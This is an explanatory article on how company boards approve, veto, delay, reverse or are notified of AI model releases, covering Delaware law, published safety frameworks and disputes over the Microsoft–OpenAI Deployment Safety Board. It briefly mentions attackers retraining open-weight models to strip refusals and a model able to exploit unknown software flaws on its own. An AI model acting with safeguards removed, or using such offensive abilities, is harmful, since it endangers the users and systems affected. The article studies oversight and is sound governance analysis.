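# Board rights over AI releases: approval, veto, delay, reversal and notification

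## Who decides that an AI model is released?

A developer releases an AI model when it makes the model available to people outside the company, whether to a few selected users, to the public through a service, or as files that anyone can download. Managers usually make this decision, but the company's board of directors, which has ultimate responsibility for its affairs, may also have a say. The board may have to approve a release, it may be able to veto, delay or reverse one, or managers may only have to notify it. How much control these rights give the board depends partly on company law and partly on the technology, because a company can withdraw some releases but not others.

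### The stages of a release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems whose every component is public. The levels differ largely in where the model runs. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let people use it through an application or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights, the numerical parameters that others need to run the model themselves. The four stages that matter for a board are internal use, access for selected users, general access through a service, and downloadable weights.

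Internal use comes before release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, once the system already does useful work. Employees often use versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may let them write code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that companies sometimes use models this way for a long time before the public sees them. Internal use has no clear starting point. Kwon and Casper note that developers keep adjusting an internal system and connecting it to others, without the fixed versions and launch dates that outside customers expect. Their subject is regulation, but directors who wanted to vote on internal use would face the same problem, and would first have to decide which changes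 amount to a new system.

In early 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, saw signs of worrying abilities in a model named Claude Mythos Preview. It held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before opening an early version to its staff on February 24. This was the company's first such review, according to the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and risks. Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic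 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company therefore made at least three decisions in under four months about who could use this class of model. A board with a right over "the release" would have needed to know which of these decisions the right covered.

As long as a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can update the safety filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off access or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. Directors who learn of a problem after the launch can therefore still respond, but they cannot undo harm that has already happened, and customers may have built products on the model by then.

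A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these options, so its board has to have its say before publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes such releases as irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined users can still find copies elsewhere. When OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, it acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain them to remove their refusals, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Before the release, its researchers therefore deliberately retrained the larger model for harmful work in biology and computer security. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High"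 level of dangerous capability.

Some developers plan to move a model through the stages one at a time, but the plan can fail. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied the risks between releases. In 2022, Stability AI also planned a staged release for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, which it hosted first and meant to make downloadable later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman. A board that had waited to vote on the downloadable release would have been too late to stop it.

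### The board, its committees and the officers

Like most large American companies, Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business and affairs to be managed by its board or "under the direction" of the board, unless the statute or the corporation's charter (its founding document, also called the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. Stockholders normally elect the directors and can remove them. The directors act as a group, by voting.

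Officers are the chief executive and other senior managers. Under section 142, the bylaws or a board resolution set their titles and duties. Wolters Kluwer's *Powers and duties of corporation directors and officers* (2026) says that the board usually makes major policy and business decisions, while officers run daily operations. The State of Delaware's guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, accepts that directors have to rely on subordinates but says they should read critically what managers give them. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports.

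The phrase "or under the direction" allows this delegation. Neither section mentions product launches, so a release falls to management with the rest of the daily business unless the board has kept the decision for itself through the charter, the bylaws or a resolution. A reserved matter is a decision that managers may not take without the consent of a named body.

Without such a reservation, it can be hard to tell whether a release is daily business or major policy. A minor chatbot update looks routine, but the first release of a model that can break into operating systems looks much more like major policy. Section 141 contains no test for making this distinction, and in practice the managers are likely to make it, since they are the first to know what the company is about to launch.

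A board can also delegate its authority to a committee of its members. Under section 141(c), the board of any company incorporated since July 1996 may give a committee of one or more directors all its powers, with two exceptions: the committee may not change the bylaws, and it may not approve or recommend matters that the statute requires stockholders to approve, other than the election or removal of directors. Releasing a model ordinarily falls under neither exception, so a board can delegate the whole decision to a committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which may hold back releases, is a board committee of this kind. The company's Safety Advisory Group is an internal review body and has none of the board's powers under section 141(c).

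Developers usually set out their internal review procedures in a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess severe risks from their models and who decides how to respond. Many of these frameworks' commitments are if-then commitments, in which the company promises to apply stated safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that it has reached a stated level of dangerous capability.

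Who is in charge differs between the frameworks. At the chipmaker NVIDIA, a model at the fourth of five risk levels needs approval from a business unit leader, and one at the fifth needs approval from an independent committee, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's published risk assessment. But a company may hold back a model for reasons outside its framework. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale, though it stated that its framework did not require this. A board right that applied only when a model crossed a framework threshold might not have covered that decision.

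### Why companies separate proposing from approving

*Separation of Ownership and Control*, by the economists Fama and Jensen (1983), offers an explanation of why boards exist that fits AI release decisions well. It divides decisions into four steps: proposing a course of action (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring the results and rewarding or penalising the people responsible (monitoring). Initiation and implementation make up "decision management", and ratification and monitoring make up "decision control". At an AI developer, the research and product teams propose a launch and, once it has been ratified, carry it out.

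They hypothesised that an organisation whose managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions survives by separating management from control. The people with detailed knowledge should propose decisions and carry them out, because that knowledge is hard to pass on. If they also approved their own proposals, they could more easily benefit themselves at the owners' expense. The board provides this separation at the top of the organisation. It also delegates much of the approval, but keeps the right to approve and monitor major initiatives.

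This is a theory of why a certain form of organisation lasts, and it offers only limited reassurance about any particular board. Fama and Jensen expected the most influential directors to be the company's own managers, because they know the business best, and thought it natural for managers to nominate the outside directors when internal controls work well. Outside directors probably depend on managers even more than usual when the question is as technical as whether a model is dangerous.

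The theory is also about protecting owners, but a release may harm people who own no shares. Anthropic made this point when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect a majority of the company's directors. It argued that AI may have unusually large effects on outsiders, while the ordinary mechanisms of company law push directors towards stockholders' financial interests.

Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, is a partial remedy. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term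 benefit. In Anthropic's view, PBC status legally allows its board to consider effects on outsiders when it decides, for example, "whether to deploy a particular AI system".

A PBC director's balancing duty is loose. A director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty, and stockholders can only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. PBC status affects what directors may weigh if a release decision reaches them, but it does not move that decision from the managers to the board.

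### What a specific right adds

A majority of the board can already order the chief executive to stop a planned release, and can ordinarily dismiss one who refuses. Fama and Jensen regarded the power to hire, fire and ratify as common to all boards of this kind. A special right over releases can add to these powers by setting what information the board receives, when it can decide, how many votes it needs, and what happens if it does not respond.

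Directors cannot overrule a launch if they do not know it is coming. Much of what they read comes from the officers, who may see a release as routine and not mention it. If a release needs the board's vote, managers have to bring it to the board, and the rule can also specify which test results they must include. A right to be notified, even without a vote, partly solves the same problem.

Directors can use their general power before a launch, a week afterwards or never. A late order may still limit the damage if the model runs on the company's own servers, but it achieves almost nothing if the weights are downloadable. A specific right can schedule the board's decision while every option is still open, if its wording identifies the correct stage.

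The voting threshold determines how many directors it takes to stop a release. Using the board's general power normally requires a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting, but a company can give the decision to a small committee, or require more than a majority for approval, so that a minority can block a release. Some directors who would vote to postpone a launch would not vote to dismiss a chief executive over it, and a chief executive who knows this has less reason to fear the board's general power.

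If a board has only its general power, a release goes ahead when the board does nothing, whether because the directors are divided, badly informed or not meeting that month. When a release needs the board's approval, the same inaction holds it back, and managers have to persuade the directors to act.

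## How do approval, veto, delay, reversal and notification differ?

Approval is the only one of the five rights that holds a release back if the board does nothing. The rights also differ in when the board can act, who has to start the process and what the directors know by then.

### The five rights

Under an approval right, a release cannot go ahead until the board votes yes. Managers must request that vote, and a director who thinks the test results are insufficient can decline to support the proposal.

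Under a veto right, the release goes ahead unless the board votes against it beforehand. Directors who object have to call a meeting and persuade enough colleagues before the launch, so a veto right is of little use without advance notice.

A delay right lets the board postpone a release for a set time or until the company meets a condition. If the limit is 30 days, the directors can ask for more testing, but managers may launch on day 31 even if every director still objects. A delay tied to a condition has no time limit, and its length depends on who judges whether the company has met it.

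A reversal right lets the board undo management's decision to release a model. It works much like a veto if directors use it before the launch. After the launch, they would be ordering the company to withdraw a product that people already use.

A notification right requires managers to tell the board, or another body, about a release, but includes no specific power to stop it. Directors who object must rely on their general authority over the officers.

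The table compares the rights without deadlines or special conditions. But under a rule of deemed approval, which treats silence until a deadline as consent, an approval right has the same default as a veto right.

| | Approval | Veto | Delay | Reversal | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the board acts | Before release | Before release | Usually before release | After managers decide, before or after release | It receives notice, but need not act |
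| Who takes the first step | Managers, by asking for a vote | Directors who object | Directors who want more time | Directors who disagree with the decision | Managers, by telling the board |
| What silence does | Holds the release back | Lets it go ahead | Lets it go ahead | Leaves management's decision in place | Lets it go ahead |
| How long the effect lasts | A refusal lasts until the board votes yes | Until managers make a new proposal that the board does not veto | For the set time, or until the company meets the condition | Until managers take a new decision that the board leaves in place, though copies of published weights remain | No direct effect |
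| What information comes with the right | Whatever managers need to win the vote | Only what the rule makes managers send in advance | As for a veto, plus evidence on whether the condition is met | The decision and any reasons for it, and after launch also evidence from real use | The notice and whatever the rule attaches to it |
| Who bears the cost if silence is a mistake | The company and the people waiting for the model | People whom the release harms | People whom the release harms | People whom the release harms, and customers if a withdrawal comes late | People whom the release harms |

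The last row affects how quickly somebody corrects a mistake. When a safe model is waiting for a vote, the managers know about the delay and will press the directors to meet. The people whom an unsafe model might harm usually do not know that a decision is pending, and have nobody to press. If the board instead acts and wrongly stops a safe release, the mistake harms the company and its customers under any of the rights.

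### Divided boards and absent directors

Delaware's rules for board votes show how the same events can have opposite results. Under section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, a majority of all the directors must be present for the board to act. This minimum is called a quorum. The board then decides by a majority of the directors present. A company can change both rules within limits. By default, a board of five needs three directors to hold a meeting, and three votes to decide anything when all five attend.

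Suppose all five directors attend, two want to release a model, two do not, and one abstains. A motion to approve the release would get two votes and fail, and so would a motion to veto it. The board has reached no decision in either case, but the release stops under an approval right and goes ahead under a veto right. The director who abstained has in effect sided with the opponents under an approval right and with the supporters under a veto right, perhaps without meaning to.

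Abstaining also differs from being absent when approval requires a majority of the directors present. If two directors support a release, one opposes it and two attend but abstain, the motion to approve gets two votes out of five and fails. If those last two directors are absent instead, the motion gets two votes out of three and passes.

If the company can reach only two of the five directors before the launch date, the board has no quorum and can neither approve nor veto the release. The release then waits under an approval right and goes ahead under a veto right, even if both directors would have voted the other way. The two directors cannot act by written consent instead, because section 141(f) requires every director's consent for action without a meeting. However, directors can attend by telephone, and the bylaws can lower the quorum to as little as a third of the board unless the charter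 forbids it. On a board of five, that would be two directors, and both would have to agree.

Empty seats count towards the total used to determine a board's quorum. In the Delaware case *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the last remaining director on a three-seat board issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary. He had no authority to do so because one director out of three is not a quorum. For a committee, however, the statute counts only the members then serving. A committee of four normally needs three members for a quorum, but if two resign, the remaining two can meet and act together.

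A higher voting threshold makes a release harder if the board must approve it, but easier if the board can only veto it. If a board of five needs four votes to act, any two directors can block a release under an approval right by withholding their votes, and under a veto right they can stop the board from vetoing it. A company that required a larger majority out of caution would therefore weaken its board's check on releases if the board held only a veto.

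### How much difference the default makes

As an invented example, suppose that the board meets in time for 80% of proposed releases. When it meets, it rejects 60% of the unsafe ones and none of the safe ones.

Under an approval right, an unsafe release goes ahead only if the board meets (an 80% chance) and fails to see the danger (a 40% chance), so 32% of unsafe releases go ahead. Under a veto right, the board stops an unsafe release only if it meets and rejects it (a 60% chance), so 48% are stopped and 52% go ahead. The approval right also holds up 20% of safe releases because the board does not meet, while the veto right holds up none.

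The gap between approval and veto is 20 percentage points for both unsafe and safe releases, which equals the chance that the board does not meet in time. Suppose the board meets in time with probability *m* and, when it meets, rejects an unsafe release with probability *r*. The share of unsafe releases that go ahead is then *m*(1 − *r*) under approval and 1 − *mr* under veto, a difference of 1 − *m*. This difference does not depend on how well the board judges releases, because both rules give the same result whenever the board makes a decision.

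| Board meets in time | Rejects unsafe releases | Unsafe releases that go ahead: approval | Unsafe releases that go ahead: veto | Safe releases held up: approval | Safe releases held up: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 32% | 52% | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 38% | 43% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 90% | 8% | 28% | 20% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 64% | 84% | 20% | 0% |

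A board that nearly always meets gets almost the same results from either right, and would gain more from better judgment than from a different default. In the third row, a board that meets only half the time lets through fewer unsafe releases under an approval right than one that meets more often, but only because it lets through fewer releases overall and only half of the safe ones.

The choice between approval and veto depends on whether a release that the board has not examined should be held or allowed to proceed. If 5% of unexamined releases are unsafe, there are 19 safe ones for every unsafe one. Approval then causes less expected harm than veto if one unsafe release does more than 19 times as much harm as holding up one safe release. The ratio may well be lower than that for a routine chatbot update, but it could be far higher for downloadable weights with dangerous abilities, because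 the company cannot take them back.

The calculation leaves out two things. The first is that managers may be able to resubmit a proposal if the board doesn't meet. If they keep resubmitting until it does, and its first decision is final, an approval right eventually lets through all the safe releases and 40% of the unsafe ones. A veto right still lets through 52% of the unsafe ones, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. Those 12 points are unsafe releases that the board would have rejected but did not meet in time to stop.

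The rule may also change how often the board meets. Managers who need the board's approval have a reason to find a date when the directors are free, which they lack if a release can go ahead without a vote. If the board met in time for 95% of releases under an approval right but only 60% under a veto right, 38% of unsafe releases would go ahead under the approval right and 64% under the veto right. That gap of 26 points is wider than in the original example and might be closer to what a company would see.

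### Misleading labels

Companies and journalists use these words loosely, so the name of a right is a poor guide to how it works. For example, a right to delay a release can work as a veto if the delay has no end date. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee and full board authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". If the committee itself judges when that has happened, it can hold a model back indefinitely. Ordering a delay also changes the default. Until then, the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing, but afterwards the model stays back until the committee is satisfied, as it would under an approval right.

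Others have described the same committee's power differently. Delaware's attorney general, in an announcement in Delaware News (2025), listed the power to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel ...*, also wrote that the committee could halt releases. But its chair, Zico Kolter, told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays" until the company had taken certain measures. Managers can refuse a request, so taken literally, this would be hardly any power. Kolter was probably speaking loosely, since the state's announcement refers to "power and authority". He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

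News outlets also described an earlier OpenAI right imprecisely. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its safety framework, the chief executive or a delegate made the decisions and the board could reverse them. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) called this "veto power". Business Insider used the same word and reported that final authority would lie with the board rather than with Sam Altman, the chief executive. The news site Voicebot used the headline *OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power and Forms in Generative AI Safety Advisory Group*, but the OpenAI statement it quoted mentioned only a right to reverse decisions. Reuters was more exact and used OpenAI's verb, "reverse", in a report that The Express Tribune published as *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

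Under either a veto or a right of reversal, the executives' decision stands unless the board acts, so the press was not entirely wrong to call OpenAI's reversal right a veto. In both of the scenarios that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its framework, the executives accept a safety plan, the board "does not overrule" them, and the work continues without a board vote. But a veto right guarantees the directors a chance to object before the launch, while OpenAI's rules set no waiting period between the executives' decision and the release. If the executives waited a week, the directors could reverse the decision before the launch. If they launched the same afternoon, the directors might only be able to withdraw a model already in use. OpenAI did promise to send the directors documents without their having to ask, which would have given them some warning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published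 in April 2025, kept the right to reverse decisions.

Researchers can also group different rights together. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers. For board-level oversight of risk, they gave 90% both to OpenAI, whose board may reverse a decision, and to the South Korean company Naver, whose board or risk committee makes the final decision. If Naver's managers have to wait for that decision, a board that did nothing would hold back a release at Naver but let it go ahead at OpenAI. The score was meant to measure oversight by a board committee, not what happens when a board doesn't act, so anyone using it to compare the two companies' control over releases would miss this difference. Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks often leave unclear who has the final decision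 or a veto.

### Triggers and exceptions

What a right covers matters as much as its type. A company may need its board's approval only for certain releases, or for something other than the release itself.

Anthropic's current safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains an approval right with two limits. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's risk report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. If managers conclude that the model is safe enough without that comparison, the rule does not require a vote. The vote is also on the report, and may not coincide with any particular launch, because Anthropic publishes the report every three to six months and it covers models already in public use.

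Under an earlier version of the policy, according to Stelling and colleagues, the board received reports on the models' capabilities and safeguards. Before Anthropic deployed a model, the Trust received the deployment decision, the safeguards report and any feedback. These were notification rights and carried no vote, but they applied whether or not the company had used an argument about its competitors.

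A narrow approval right can stop fewer unsafe releases than a broad notification right. Suppose the board from the first example has an approval right that covers only a quarter of unsafe releases, and it never hears about the others. It holds back 68% of the covered releases, which is 17% of all unsafe releases. Now suppose the board has no vote but gets timely notice of every release, and the directors are willing to use their general power in only half of the cases in which they would have voted no. They stop 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%, of all unsafe releases. With these numbers, the approval right stops more unsafe releases only if it covers more than about 35% of them.

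Managers often decide whether a trigger applies, and they may have reasons to find that it does not. Anthropic made a similar point when it rewrote its own policy. Williams and Freund report that the old rules required costly safeguards, or even a pause, at higher capability thresholds, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. Requiring a board vote at the same point would probably create a weaker form of this incentive. According to Delaware News, OpenAI's committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. Its power to delay therefore does not depend on a finding that a threshold has been reached, and in this respect it reaches further than an approval right that applies only above a threshold.

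Exceptions can also narrow a right. An approval rule that exempted access for selected partners would not have covered Anthropic's first release of Claude Mythos Preview outside the company.

"Approval" may also refer to a decision other than the release itself. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve its choice of reviewers. This may improve the information the trustees receive, but it does not give them a vote on any release.

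Williams and Freund suggest a more direct rule, requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability level before Anthropic deployed it. The board would vote on the release itself, and the model's capabilities would trigger that vote, rather than the company's justification for its decision. Managers would still have considerable influence over whether a vote was required if their own staff ran the capability tests.

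## What happens when the board must approve before release?

An approval right works only if managers ask for approval. The best-documented example in AI is a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, and former insiders say most of its problems arose before any vote. Anthropic has a narrower rule. Its directors must sometimes approve a risk report, but they do not vote on the release itself.

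### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company can release a new model to the public. In a 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold".

Microsoft described the procedure in its own statement for the summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one went to the joint board before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Staff documented the risks they had looked for, measured and reduced, including the results of adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. It said the companies set up the joint process in 2021 and had used it for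 several models, including GPT-4.

Despite its name, this was not a board of directors. In its description, Microsoft names no members, gives no voting rule, and doesn't explain what would happen if one company went ahead without approval, which soon became the main question.

### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, described one such case in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished in 2024. He said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which neither company had yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

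Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this at the time, saying the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Lindsey Held, OpenAI's spokesperson, replied to the former employees' criticisms in general terms, saying the company was proud of its safety record.

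Later accounts support Kokotajlo. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, in *OpenAI #12*, of an investigation by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman allowed Microsoft to test GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval and did not tell OpenAI's directors about the breach. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an article about the 2026 trial, also describes the test as a deployment of GPT-4 and lists it among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023.

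These accounts may all come from the same few insiders, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. But if only a predecessor of the safety board existed in early 2023, as in Shaw's version, it is odd that Microsoft dated the joint process to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models it had covered. The test probably used a version of GPT-4 and probably went ahead without approval. Outsiders had little chance of noticing, because Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India, as Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* pointed out.

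If so, the bypass also changed the effect of the safety board doing nothing. Before the test, the board could have held the model back simply by not approving it. Once the test was running, it would continue unless the board told Microsoft to withdraw a product that people were already using. When managers ignore an approval right, the approving body is left with at most a right to reverse the release, and that right is weak if the body cannot discipline the managers who bypassed it.

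### What OpenAI's directors were told

OpenAI's own directors relied on others to tell them what the joint board had decided. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Hagey's book on OpenAI. The joint board may have refused the other two or not yet considered them. Either way, the directors believed a safety check was complete when it was not, so they had no reason to ask further questions.

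Another dispute concerned whether a model needed approval at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about it in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought against Altman and the company. She said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not have to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Zvi Mowshowitz identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that the company's head lawyer denied giving that advice.

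It is less clear that the model escaped review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without review, Piedmont Exedra reported. But Murati testified that she sent the model to the safety board anyway, and she was in a better position to know than Molo. If she is right, the approval rule held in this case because she did not act on what Altman, the chief executive, had told her.

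OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in an advisory verdict, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what happened at the safety board.

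David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was one of Musk's expert witnesses. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but the principle is sound. If a company penalises managers for bypassing approval only when the release goes badly, a manager who is confident in a model has little reason to wait.

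Simple procedures could have prevented much of this without requiring the approving body to understand the model any better. The joint board could have sent its decisions to OpenAI's directors in writing. Anyone claiming that a model was exempt could have been required to get a signed note from the lawyers, and engineers could have been required to see a recorded approval before switching on access.

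### Approval in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

From September 2023, Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The framework originally relied on this commitment rather than a vote. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust later held notification rights under the framework, but these did not include a vote either.

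The promise to pause had an exception for competitors' behaviour. Williams and Freund report that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 dropped the promise and made comparison with competitors an ordinary part of the company's reasoning. It also introduced a vote for cases where the company relies on that comparison.

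The dates below, and most of the changes since 2025, come from Anthropic's own log of the policy.

| Version | In force from | What it meant for control over releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | The exception becomes broader |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Anthropic adds and divides capability thresholds |
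| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | No direct change; a security standard becomes narrower |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | The promise to pause ends; the board and the Trust must approve certain risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Anthropic makes clear that it may still pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews, approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings |
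| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Anthropic refines how it updates the risk assessment for individual models between reports |

None of the log's entries mentions a board vote on each release. The rule in version 3.0 works as follows:

1. Anthropic writes its regular risk report, which also covers any internal model that the company thinks could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones.
2. The report assesses both the overall risk and the marginal risk compared with competitors' models. It also gives the company's reasons for going ahead.
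3. If those reasons do not depend on marginal risk, the rule requires no vote.
4. If they depend on it even partly, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

Marginal risk deserves this extra check because each company can truthfully report none while together they keep the danger in place. Suppose that five companies offer models that would be equally useful to an attacker, and that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% as long as at least one of the models is available. If one company withdraws its model, the chance is still 1%, so each company's marginal risk is zero. This argument can be correct, but it should not be left to the people who want to launch the model, because it suits them too well. The trustees are better placed than most to question it because they have no financial stake in the company.

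The vote approves the report, not the release, so a refusal affects the release only indirectly. As Williams and Freund describe the rule, it does not require the company to withdraw a model if the board or the Trust refuses. A refusal would embarrass the company and might well change its plans. But if the directors fail to act, the report remains unapproved and a model that is already public stays public, as it would under a right of reversal. The rule would come closer to approval of a release if Anthropic waited for the vote before launching.

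The rule also gives managers a reason to avoid arguing from marginal risk. They need two approvals if they write that a model is dangerous but adds little risk beyond competitors' models, and none if they write that the overall risk is low. The second claim is harder to defend when a model is very capable, but Anthropic's own staff are the first to judge it. Version 3.0 required outside review only in the rare case that a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. "Highly capable" roughly meant that the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields. Williams and Freund objected in March 2026 that the company would effectively be assessing itself.

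Version 3.2 partly addressed this objection the following month by letting the Trust request an outside review itself. When a report needs the Trust's approval, the trustees could request a review first and withhold their vote until they have read the results. When a report does not rely on marginal risk, the Trust can still request a review but has no vote on the report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, so the trustees can reject a reviewer who seems too close to the company but cannot appoint their own.

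### Who signs off at other companies

Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A company can publish such a policy without having its directors approve releases. At Microsoft, for example, a Responsible AI Council of senior staff dealt with difficult questions, and its co-chairs in 2023 were the company's president and its chief technology officer.

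| Company | Who decides | Directors or executives? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI jointly (2023) | The Deployment Safety Board, for models above a capability threshold | Neither company's board of directors |
| Microsoft (2023) | Internal product reviews, with the Responsible AI Council for difficult questions | Executives |
| OpenAI | Executives decide, but the board can reverse the decision and a board committee can delay the release | Executives, unless directors step in |
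| Anthropic | An officer decides how a new model changes the risk assessment; the board and the Trust approve some risk reports | An officer between reports; directors and trustees for some reports |
| NVIDIA | A business unit leader at the fourth of five risk levels, an independent committee at the fifth | An executive, then a committee |
| Naver | The board or its risk committee | Directors |

Naver is the only company in the table whose directors routinely make the final decision on a release. At the other companies, directors can intervene, or they approve something other than the release.

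### The case for a board vote above a capability threshold

Williams and Freund only briefly suggest a board vote above a certain capability level, and they do not propose a level or a voting rule. They expect such commitments to burden the company relatively little and make it meaningfully more accountable.

The suggestion fits well with Anthropic's reason for giving up its promise to pause. The company argued that a developer that stops alone falls behind less careful competitors and loses its influence over safety. Even if this is right, it is a much weaker argument against a board vote, because a vote might take a few days and would often end in approval. A company can therefore promise its directors a vote whatever its competitors do. The directors would have to look at the evidence before the launch and could not later claim that they weren't consulted.

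The Deployment Safety Board had almost the same design, with a capability threshold that triggered a vote, so its history is the best guide to how the proposal might fail. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo suggests someone other than the managers who want to launch a model should decide whether it needs a vote. The test in India suggests the rule should cover trials with ordinary users in a single country, which a product team may not consider a release.

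The most obvious objection is that waiting for approval would delay releases. If four models a year crossed the threshold and each vote took five days, each of those launches would come at most five days later, and less if the directors read the test results as they arrived. Delay would do more harm if managers had to wait for a vote before adding a safeguard to a model already in use, so the rule should probably exempt changes that only reduce risk.

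A fixed date for the vote may do more damage than the wait, because it can force staff to cut their testing short. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own deadlines. In its first year under the policy, it completed one round of evaluations three days late, said the extra time had produced better tests, and then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A board can avoid this problem by voting when the tests are finished, but this gives managers less certainty about the launch.

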